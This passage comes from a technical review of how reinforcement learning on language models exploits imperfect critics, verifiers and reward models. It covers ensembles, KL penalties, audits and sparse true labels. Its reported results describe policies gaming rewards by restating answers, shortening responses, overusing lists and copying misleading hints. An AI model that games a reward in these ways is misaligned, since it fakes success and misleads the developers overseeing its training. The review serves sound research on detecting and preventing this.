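The reference scores don't depend on the new response, so subtracting them leaves the average update unchanged. Shen and colleagues derive a formula in which the average contrastive reward shrinks in proportion to J, and argue that this reduces the influence of unreliable scores. But random errors already shrink the ordinary update by the same factor. The gains may instead come from less noise, or from scaling the rewards back up after the subtraction, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

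Subtracting a reference score can change the average update if a non-linear step follows. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use

reward = σ(score − reference score)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The reward is 0.5 when the two responses score equally, and it levels off towards 1 as the new response pulls ahead. This works like a soft cut-off with a different position for each question.

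Subtracting a baseline is especially important for reward models trained on pairs of responses, because adding a constant to all of a question's scores doesn't change their training loss. The same score can therefore mean a good response to one question and a poor response to another. RFPO's critic learned to predict outcomes of 0 and 1, so its scores have a common scale, but it can still score all the responses to a question too high or too low.

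Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and had another language model compare its responses with those of the starting policy. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, adjusted for length, while the policy trained with their sigmoid and reference responses won 70.8%. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but the sigmoid without a reference did much worse. Rescaling scores by the lowest and highest seen so far, with no reference response, reached 67.0%, so much of the benefit seems to come from limiting the reward. This simpler method got worse during a second pass, while the sigmoid with references remained fairly stable.

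The method helped less with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-score policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while the sigmoid policy's also declined but ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues think a major benefit of bounded rewards is that they make PPO's critic easier to train. RFPO wouldn't gain this benefit because its critic is frozen. Fu and colleagues tested only dialogue preferences, not reasoning problems.

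*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses reference responses as limits instead of subtracting their scores. The prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The verifier checks only the constraints, so the policy can earn a full reward without properly answering the request.

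To discourage this, they measure how likely the starting policy would be to write the response given only the request. They compare this likelihood with those of two reference responses, one written with the constraints and one without. A response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus if its likelihood falls between the two. It earns no bonus above the upper limit, because rewarding likelihood without a limit had led the policy to repeat phrases. Unlike a baseline, this bonus depends on the response, so it can change which response training favours.

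Across five model set-ups, training with the verifier alone raised the average constraint score from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. With the limits, quality was 4.6, but the constraint score rose by less than half as much, to 34.6%.

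## Ensembles and limits on how far the policy moves

Subtracting a baseline leaves the errors that favour one response over another. Comparing scores from several critics, called an ensemble, can expose some of these errors if the critics make different ones. A developer can also limit how far training moves the policy, so that the policy has less opportunity to exploit errors.

### Three ways to combine scores

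Suppose k critics give a response the scores v₁ to vₖ. The three common rules for turning these scores into one reward are

mean = (v₁ + … + vₖ) ÷ k

minimum = the lowest of v₁, …, vₖ

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so the third rule lowers the reward when the critics disagree. The developer chooses λ, which is unrelated to the λ in GAE.

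The table gives two examples with three critics and λ = 0.5. In the first, each critic overrates a different unusual wrong answer. In the second, all three critics give higher scores to short responses.

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate errors** | | | | | | |
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Odd wrong answer X | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
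| Odd wrong answer Y | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Odd wrong answer Z | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| **Shared length bias** | | | | | | |
| Long, correct | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Short, wrong | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

When the errors are separate, a policy trained on any one critic would learn to give the answer that critic overrates. Taking the minimum score removes the error completely, because two other critics score that answer correctly. Taking the mean removes enough of the error to put the correct answer first. When the critics share a bias, the short wrong response leads by 0.10 under every rule. The variance penalty is close to zero in this case because the critics agree almost perfectly.

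The mean works in the first example partly because no score is above 1. If scores had no upper limit and one critic gave answer X a score of 5, the mean would be 1.8, twice the correct answer's score, while the penalised mean would be −0.76. But for scores between 0 and 1, the variance among three critics can't exceed 0.22, so λ = 0.5 subtracts at most 0.11. A developer whose critics predict probabilities would need a larger λ for the penalty to have much effect.

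Taking the minimum of the critics' scores raises false negatives, because one critic's mistake is enough to reject a correct response. RFPO's calibrated critic wrongly accepted about 7% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejected about 6% of correct ones. Real critics' errors are unlikely to be independent, but if three critics with these error rates did err independently, requiring all three to accept a response would cut false positives to 0.03% and raise false negatives to 17%. A majority vote would reduce both, to about 1.4% false positives and 1.0% false negatives.

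The critics' scores also need to be on a common scale. Between two checkpoints of RFPO's critic, the best cut-off rose from 0.46 to 1.08. The minimum of the two checkpoints' scores would usually be the earlier one's, so the later one would have little effect. Reward models trained on pairs of responses have a similar problem, because each can add its own constant to all of a question's scores.

### Tests on preference data

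Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true reward. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they reversed 25% of these choices at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seed, which set both the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training data.

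The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final true reward by up to about 30% compared with the average single proxy, and by up to about 75% when some labels were reversed. Using the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's scores did not lead to over-optimisation, but using the plain mean did when some labels were reversed.

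With PPO and no KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing true reward. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy then improved much less. Ensembles still helped when the proxies were about as large as the policy, at 1.3 billion parameters.

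This design probably favours ensembles, because random label errors have no pattern for all five proxies to learn, whereas human raters may share a preference, such as one for longer answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They also tested whether it matters how the reward models in an ensemble come to differ. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. One type of ensemble combined five reward models with different pretraining, and the other combined five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

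On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of online posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining picked the same summary more often, and they also tended to score each other's picks too highly.

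This made ensembles more useful when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected response above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90.0% for one whose members didn't. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

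The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they used a separate language model as the judge. A developer who checks an ensemble with another model trained on the same labels could also miss some over-optimisation.

No ensemble prevented the policy from exploiting errors that all its members shared. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data, but about half of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to be wrong.

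The list example shows that a shared error needn't come from an obvious pattern in the labels, since lists were no more common among the preferred responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reveal uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data, all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training then moves the policy towards responses that every member overrates.

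### Measuring distance from the training data

An ensemble's disagreement is an indirect sign that a response is unfamiliar. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure unfamiliarity with a single reward model. Before producing a score, a reward model represents the question and response as a list of numbers, e, called an embedding. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The uncertainty is

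uncertainty = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

M = λI + sum of e eᵀ over the training responses

Here b sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. M measures how much training data lies in each direction of the embedding space.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, λ = 1, and all 99 training responses have the embedding (1, 0). M is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. With b = 1, a new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. A developer can compute M⁻¹ once before training, so the estimate takes far less compute than running several reward models.

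Subtracting each response's uncertainty from its score can be too cautious, because the worst case for one response may require different critic weights from the worst case for another. Zhang and colleagues look for a single set of plausible weights that gives the policy's responses the lowest average score relative to a set of reference responses. The policy then trains on scores from those weights. In tests on dialogue and summaries, this worked better than ordinary PPO and than penalising each response separately.

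The formula assumes an infinitely wide network and measures only the uncertainty in the final weights. It can flag a response unlike the training data, but not a familiar kind of response that the model misjudges. RFPO's critic had seen many short responses in training, so this method might not have flagged the short responses the policy learned to write in the raw-score run.

### Correlated errors among judges

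Averaging helps less when errors are correlated. If k models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean has the same error variance as the mean of

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0 this equals k, and with ρ = 1 it equals 1. For any ρ above 0, it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many models the developer adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation among nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. With the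 same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have been correct about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so agreement among critics may be weak evidence that a response deserves its reward.

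Using models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.436 within them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple vote on another.

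Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a reasonable answer that most people didn't give. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 1.99. Kohli didn't use the judges as a training reward. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and train on the same responses could have even more strongly correlated errors.

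The effective number describes average error, but training moves a policy towards outputs that exploit particular errors. With 2.18 effective votes, averaging nine judges reduces the typical size of an error by about a third, but it doesn't reduce an error that all nine make equally. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for optimised policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the one that would be best for the members' average reward. If that average is biased, adding more members with the same bias doesn't correct it.

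### Small critics as a baseline

The closest recent test on reasoning tasks uses an ensemble of critics for the baseline, but its reward comes from outside the critics. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyPPO, which replaces PPO's usual large critic with two small ones and averages their forecasts.

Liu and colleagues first trained two critics from the same pretrained model on the same responses, but this helped little because their forecasts were nearly identical. They then divided the responses to each question between the critics, so that if the policy writes 32 responses, each critic trains on 16 of them. This made the forecasts differ more and improved the policy. The paper's abstract describes training each critic on separate shards of questions, but the method avoids this because each critic's forecasts could then become unreliable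 on the other critic's questions.

For a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic gave poor guidance, but two critics of that size worked. Two 4-billion-parameter critics gave the best results, about 3 points above GRPO on average across four mathematics tests. Using four or eight critics brought no comparable gain. AsyPPO also used about 20% less memory than PPO with a full-sized critic.

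Averaging accounted for only part of the improvement. AsyPPO also skips updates at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most closely, on the assumption that little is left to learn there. It encourages the policy to vary its output except at the 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most. In separate tests on a smaller policy, these two changes improved accuracy by about 6 and 7 points, respectively.

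The mean of the critics' estimates worked better than the minimum, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that overestimation isn't a major problem. That conclusion applies when the critics supply a baseline, where an overestimate mainly adds noise. If they supplied the reward, the policy could learn to produce responses that they overestimate, and the minimum might then be more useful. Splitting the responses probably wouldn't remove a shared length bias, because short responses would be correct more often in both halves.

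An ensemble of critics appears to be untested as the only reward on unlabelled questions. RFPO uses one critic, and Gupta and Joshi list combining judges among the remedies that nobody had tested inside reinforcement learning by September 2026. The extra computation wouldn't rule it out. By the earlier estimate, RFPO needs 10PT operations per step outside response generation, and each extra critic of the same size would add a forward pass of 2PT. Three critics would therefore need 14PT, still less than PPO's 16PT, although each would take up memory. Training critics whose errors differ is the harder problem. Based on Eisenstein and colleagues' results, they should at least start from models with different pretraining.

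### KL penalties

A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from where it started, whatever the critic's errors are. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. Policies trained with penalties of different strengths followed the same over-optimisation curve, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier on it, much as ending training sooner would have. At a given divergence, the penalty did raise the proxy reward, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

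This is compatible with Coste and colleagues' finding that combining a small penalty with an ensemble helps. The ensemble changes the reward, so the policy can move further before its true reward falls. The penalty then stops the policy before it reaches the errors that the ensemble still has.

Choosing the penalty is difficult because a small difference in divergence can change accuracy a lot. In the three-answer example, accuracy is 95% at a divergence of 1.16 and 71% at 1.59. If the critic scored the odd wrong answers 0.85 instead of 0.95, accuracy would keep rising past a divergence of 1.59. The right limit therefore depends on errors the developer can't see without true labels.

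The divergence also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A policy can reach the limit by changing its wording in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can do damage even under a tight limit. RFPO has no KL penalty, so it relies on the calibrated reward and the way it updates the policy for protection.

### A budget based on the number of labels

Labelled data also limits how far it is useful for a policy to move. The earlier formula from Aouad and colleagues' September 2026 analysis is a simplified form of their upper bound on the improvement in true reward, which is

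σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of response quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the chance that a response in the dataset is also relevant to a new question.

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any positive number t, a policy that stays within a divergence of K can improve the average quality of its responses by at most

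K ÷ t + t × σ² ÷ 2

Setting t = √(2K) ÷ σ makes the two terms equal and gives the tightest bound, σ × √(2K). The limit from M reflects the earlier point that the labels can't identify a response much better than the best one in the dataset.

Under this analysis, the divergence budget K should grow in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy doesn't use all the information in the labels. In best-of-n sampling, where the divergence is roughly log n − 1, this means n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

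The formula shows how the budget should grow but doesn't give an exact stopping point. The budget depends on p, which is hard to measure. With 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 9.9 if p = 1 and 5.3 if p = 0.01. Aouad and colleagues didn't test the formula with reinforcement learning, which uses more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the budget may not suit PPO. A critic also learns from answers labelled right or wrong instead of from comparisons. RFPO's critic trained on 563,200 labelled rollouts, and the logarithm of that number is about 13, but that is no reason to treat a divergence of 13 as safe.

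### One update per batch

In the RFPO study, Li and colleagues also limit how much the policy changes at each step by making only one update per batch of responses. Many developers make several updates per batch to get more use out of the responses. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them, and PPO's clipping is meant to keep the updated policy from differing too much from the one that did.

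In the 74 runs discussed earlier, 8 of the 45 with one update per batch failed, compared with 23 of the 29 with more. A run counted as failed if the randomness of the policy's output fell below 35% or rose above 180% of its starting value. PPO's clipping didn't prevent these failures, since all eight runs that combined several updates per batch with RFPO's final clipping range failed.

Batch size also seems to matter. All 25 runs that made one update per batch of 1,024 responses were stable, while the eight one-update runs that failed used batches of 256 or 512. An average over 1,024 responses has half the random error of one over 256, so each step is less likely to go in a bad direction by chance. But those eight runs also used rewards that RFPO later dropped, such as the critic's raw score, so batch size may not be the only cause.

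Several updates per batch don't always cause failure. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained with AsyPPO on each response four times and still improved the policy. Li and colleagues used different rewards, models and settings, so their one-update rule may be specific to that set-up.

The rule limits the size of each step but not how far the policy moves in total. It also doesn't make the critic's score a better reward. Li and colleagues count the run with the full length correction and no cut-off as stable because the randomness of its output hardly changed. But in that run the policy learned to restate its answers and lost almost half of its peak accuracy on AIME 2026.

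## Keeping some true labels in the loop

Ensembles, KL penalties and small updates limit the damage from a critic's errors, but they don't show a developer which high-scoring responses are wrong. Identifying those responses requires outside information about correctness, and Moya and colleagues prove that data from the training run can't replace it.

### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of proof, A and B, and the policy writes both. Training depends on the verifier's rewards, not on which proofs are valid, so every response, reward and gradient in the run's record would be the same whether both kinds are valid, only A is, or only B is.

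An alarm based on that record would go off equally often whether or not there were errors to find. A program that used the record to judge A-type proofs would give the same verdict when only A is valid as when only B is, so it would be wrong in one of those cases. Any automatic adjustment meant to reduce errors without losing correct answers has the same problem. If it makes A rarer and keeps B, it reduces errors when only B is valid but loses correct answers when only A is.

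Like the earlier condition for when false positives spread, the proof assumes that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. It therefore doesn't cover runs in which the developer adds tests or retrains the critic. Allowing for wrongly rejected responses doesn't help the developer, because it only adds possibilities that the developer can't distinguish using the record.

The proof also assumes that the developer knows nothing else about correctness, and this assumption matters most in practice. Moya and colleagues prove that no guarantee holds for every possible pattern of correctness, but outside knowledge can exclude many patterns. For example, a developer who notices that B-type proofs divide by zero knows that they are invalid. Counting how often a response restates its answer, the warning sign from the RFPO run without a cut-off, also relies on outside knowledge,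 because the rewards don't mark restating as bad. Such monitors can work, but only for failures that someone recognises.

The result also covers KL penalties. If the policy's average KL divergence from its starting point is at most K, the share of responses that are false positives can change by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points for K = 0.02 and 50 for K = 0.5. The penalty limits the size of the change but can't ensure that the share falls.

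### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues add the missing information by auditing accepted responses to check whether they are correct. They use the errors they find to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would make false positives more common, then change the parameters in the opposite direction. If they audit a random fraction ρ of accepted responses, they weight each error by 1/ρ to account for errors in the responses they didn't check.

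At a strength of 1, this correction is equivalent to changing the reward of an audited false positive from 1 to 1 − 1/ρ. If the developer audits a quarter of accepted responses, that reward is −3. The other three-quarters of false positives still earn 1, so the average reward for a false positive is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, which is the true reward. Auditing fewer responses keeps the average correct but makes the updates noisier. If the developer audits only 1%, most false positives earn 1 and an occasional one earns −99.

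Making false positives less likely can also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. A second version of the correction therefore leaves out any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct response, all accepted responses are either correct or false positives, so with the acceptance rate fixed, any probability that false positives lose goes to correct responses.

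They tested both versions on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which GRPO taught a small model to copy a misleading hint. The table gives test accuracy after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. The model started at 30.5%.

| Accepted responses audited | Plain correction | Correction that preserves acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
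| 50% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 checks per run instead of 293. The more elaborate version learned faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds of full auditing compared with 65.6% for the plain one, but its final accuracy was no higher.

This was an easy case, since nearly all the errors came from one trick. A critic may have many overlapping errors, and audits that miss a rare one can't correct it. No run trained on the audited responses alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the imperfect reward on the unaudited responses contributed. These audits also cover only accepted responses. A critic also rejects some correct responses, and finding those would require checking some of the rejected ones.

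### RFPO with half the labels

Li and colleagues tested a simpler way to add labels. In one run, each response had a 50% chance of getting its reward from the verifier instead of the calibrated critic. At the end of that run, the share of responses rewarded exceeded the share that were correct by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 to 5.4 points in the runs without labels.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the labels, because the verifier scored about half the responses and its rewards match correctness by definition in this measurement. This alone halves the overall gap. Among the responses that the critic scored, the gap was 2.6 points, so the labels roughly halved the drift in the critic's own rewards, though the evidence is a single run.

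The effect on accuracy is less clear. After 300 steps, the half-labelled policy averaged 41.3% over the four test sets, close enough to the results with no labels and with a verifier that the differences could be due to chance. Over its last ten evaluations, it averaged 74.5% on AMC 2023, about the same as PPO and above all three runs without labels. On AIME 2026 it was slightly ahead of both PPO and the runs without labels, at 23.1%.

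Mixing rewards in this way can reduce the drift because an overrated response no longer earns as much as a correct one. Let f be the chance that the verifier supplies the reward. The average rewards are then:

| Response | Average reward | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, critic accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, critic accepts | 1 − f | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correct, critic rejects | f | 0.1 | 0.5 |
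| Wrong, critic rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the critic accepts both a correct response and a wrong one, even a few true labels give the correct response a higher average reward. But if the critic rejects the correct response and accepts the wrong one, the wrong one earns more on average until f passes 0.5. Weighting each correction by 1/f, as in the audits, would remove this advantage at any value of f, but it would make the updates noisier.

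"Half the labels" means labels for half the responses, not half the questions. The policy wrote eight responses to each question, and the critic scored all eight for only one question in 256, so Li and colleagues still needed known answers to almost every question. Using the critic for half the responses would save effort if an expert had to check each one, but it saves almost nothing if a label is a stored answer. The run doesn't show what would happen if most questions had no known answer.

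### Sparse labels with other imperfect rewards

Several studies have added a few true labels to rewards that don't come from a critic. These studies give only indirect evidence about critics, but they cover much smaller numbers of labels.

How often the true labels appear seems to matter. In one controlled study, checking against true labels every 10 steps only delayed the damage, while checking every 2 steps prevented collapse. If each check replaces the faulty reward for that step, these intervals correspond to f = 0.1 and f = 0.5 in the table above.

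A much smaller fraction of true labels was enough in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). The method, RLME, asks a language model "Is the answer correct?" and uses the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. With the policy acting as its own evaluator, a 4-billion-parameter model went from about 30% to over 90% on grade-school problems, almost exactly as it did with a verifier. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The policy had learned to repeat its answer and describe it as the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent this.

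They then included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for some of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of questions and declined only slightly at 1%. One possible reason is that the reward is a logarithm, which has no lower limit. If the evaluator has the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong answer, the reward is −6.9, compared with −0.1 for a probability of 0.9. A reward of 0 or 1 can't penalize the few errors exposed this way as heavily, so 1% may not be enough for RFPO.

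### Choosing which questions to label

A developer with a fixed labelling budget also has to choose which questions to label. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for majority-vote rewards in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. Training on the vote alone improved accuracy at first and then made it collapse. Before the collapse, the share of questions on which the vote was right had been falling as the policy grew more confident in its mistakes. Training was stable when they removed the questions on which the vote was wrong, which suggests that the wrong votes caused the collapse.

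Some wrong votes do more harm than others. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed with the true answer and one with the vote:

gap = √(sum over responses of (true advantage − vote advantage)²)

Suppose five of eight responses give the wrong answer 12 and three give the right answer 15. With the true label, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Using the majority vote as the label reverses the signs, and the Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7. If none of the eight responses were correct, the true label would make every advantage zero, and the distance would be 2.8. A true label is therefore more useful when some responses are correct but the majority is wrong than when none are correct.

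Computing the gap requires the true answer, so a developer can't do it before deciding what to label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts the gap with small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and how its answers split. CARE keeps the voted answer where it is probably right, gets true labels where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with true labels for 20% of the questions unless stated otherwise.

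| | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no labels | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random labels, vote for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Labels where the true gap is largest, vote for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling random questions didn't prevent collapse, and neither did labelling the questions on which the policy seemed least certain. Choosing questions by the true gap largely prevented it, but didn't improve accuracy for the smallest model. CARE was stable and did best, but it has the further advantage of dropping unreliable questions, which matters a good deal in this setting. The other methods did better when they trained only on their labelled questions than when they also used the vote on the rest, so training on a question with a bad enough reward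 can be worse than leaving it out.

A critic may be confidently wrong, as a vote can be. Labelling only the responses that score close to the cut-off would find the cases where the critic is uncertain, but it would miss wrong answers that the critic scores near 1. Some of the labels should therefore go to high-scoring responses.

### Using labelled questions to select unlabelled ones

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled questions to select which unlabelled ones to train on. In every pass through the data, the method records the policy's success rate on each labelled question and the share of responses that agree with the majority answer on each unlabelled one. If an unlabelled question's agreement rate rises in much the same way as the average success rate on labelled questions, the method trains on that question's majority answer. Training uses only labelled questions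 until there is enough history to compare.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 labelled questions and a selection from 3,000 unlabelled ones, and it averaged 42.6% on mathematics tests. The best method without labels reached 38.3% after training on 45,000 questions. Much of that difference comes from the labels, since training on just the 1,000 labelled questions gave 39.4%. Adding all 3,000 unlabelled questions without filtering them gave between 39.2% and 40.0%, so they were of little use until they were filtered. Training with labels for all 4,000 questions gave 43.1%.

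Filtering mattered even more when the unlabelled questions came from other subjects. Adding 1,000 of these without filtering lowered mathematics accuracy to between 35.2% and 38.6%, while TraPO raised it to 41.0%. A developer could try the same filter with a critic by comparing how the critic's scores change on labelled and unlabelled questions. However, an exploit that works on both could change their scores in similar ways, so the filter would need to use the verifier's results on the labelled questions.

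These results are encouraging, but Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence during training against exploitable errors, the most dangerous kind.

### Refreshing the critic

New labels can also improve the critic. The developer has the current policy answer some labelled questions, scores the responses with a verifier and trains the critic on the results. Ordinary PPO does this at every step. A developer with few labels could do it every 50 or 100 steps and use the updated critic on unlabelled questions in between.

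A frozen critic and an updated one fail in different ways. The frozen critic's errors don't change, so the policy has the whole run to find them. In RFPO's stable runs, this happened slowly. The critic still ranked answers well, but more wrong answers passed its fixed cut-off. In the flow-model experiment described earlier, the process ended in collapse.

Updating the critic without true labels can make its errors grow along with the policy's. Suppose RFPO's critic gives a wrong answer a corrected score of 0.55, just above the cut-off. The answer gets a reward of 1, and a critic trained on that reward would learn to score similar answers closer to 1. Majority votes deteriorate in a similar way. Updating alone also failed to protect RLME's long run, where the evaluator that the policy exploited was the policy itself, with its latest parameters.

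Training on true labels breaks this cycle for errors that appear in the labelled responses, but it may not help with errors that occur only on harder, unlabelled questions. An update can also shift the scale of the critic's scores, as happened between checkpoints of RFPO's critic even though it was training on verified responses. A developer would therefore have to refit the length correction and cut-off after each update, using labelled responses that the critic hasn't trained on.

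Li and colleagues didn't test a periodic refresh. The ranking stayed steady in their main runs, which suggests that refitting the cut-off might have been enough there. A refresh should matter more when the policy improves a lot or starts writing in a new way, as it did in the run where it learned to restate its answers.

### Estimating true accuracy from a small sample

Labels can also show when to stop. The obvious method is to check a random sample of responses and calculate the share that are correct, but a critic can make each label go further. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, describe a formula for this from prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Applied to a critic that marks each response 1 or 0, it is

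estimated accuracy = average verdict on N unlabelled responses + average of (true result − verdict) on n labelled responses

The first term is the critic's average verdict on a large sample, and the second corrects for the critic's average error, measured on the labelled responses. The estimate is right on average even if the critic is poor, as long as the labelled responses are drawn at random from the same kind of responses as the large sample. If the critic accepted everything, the first term would be 1, and the second would lower the estimate to the fraction of labelled responses that are correct.

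Suppose the critic accepts 60% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. The developer checks 400 others and finds 24 that the critic wrongly accepted and 8 that it wrongly rejected. The second term is (8 − 24) ÷ 400 = −0.04, so the estimated accuracy is 56%. The differences between truth and verdict have a variance of 32/400 − 0.04² = 0.0784, which gives

standard error = √(0.0784/400 + 0.24/10,000) ≈ 0.015

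Combining the critic with the 400 labels gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 59%. The 400 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.025 and an interval of about 51% to 61%. Matching the narrower interval without the critic would take about 1,120 labels.

The responses in each sample should come from different questions, because several responses to one question tend to be right or wrong together. The critic also must not have trained on the labelled questions, or its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on other questions.

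### When to stop training

A developer could make this estimate before training and again every 50 steps, and stop the run if accuracy falls clearly below its starting level. With the numbers above, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 2 points, so only a fall of roughly 4 points or more could be distinguished from noise. This check would easily detect a failure like RFPO's first raw-score run, which lost 17 points on held-out problems in 100 steps, but not changes of 1 or 2 points like those in RFPO's main runs. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 1,600 labels at each check, even with an unlimited number of unlabelled responses.

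Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If accuracy never changed and each check had an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a fall, 30 checks would produce at least one false alarm 53% of the time. Confirming any apparent fall with a fresh sample would avoid most of these. It is safer to compare with the starting policy than with the best checkpoint so far, because selecting the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy tends to favour overestimates (the winner's curse).

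Labels on an old policy's responses are hard to reuse for evaluating a new policy. Mandyam and colleagues discuss this kind of evaluation, which usually means weighting each result by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. For a language model, that weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the tokens in a response. If the new policy makes each token 0.1% more likely, a response of 4,000 tokens gets a weight of about 54, and a few such responses could dominate the estimate. For long responses, labelling a new sample from the current policy is more reliable.

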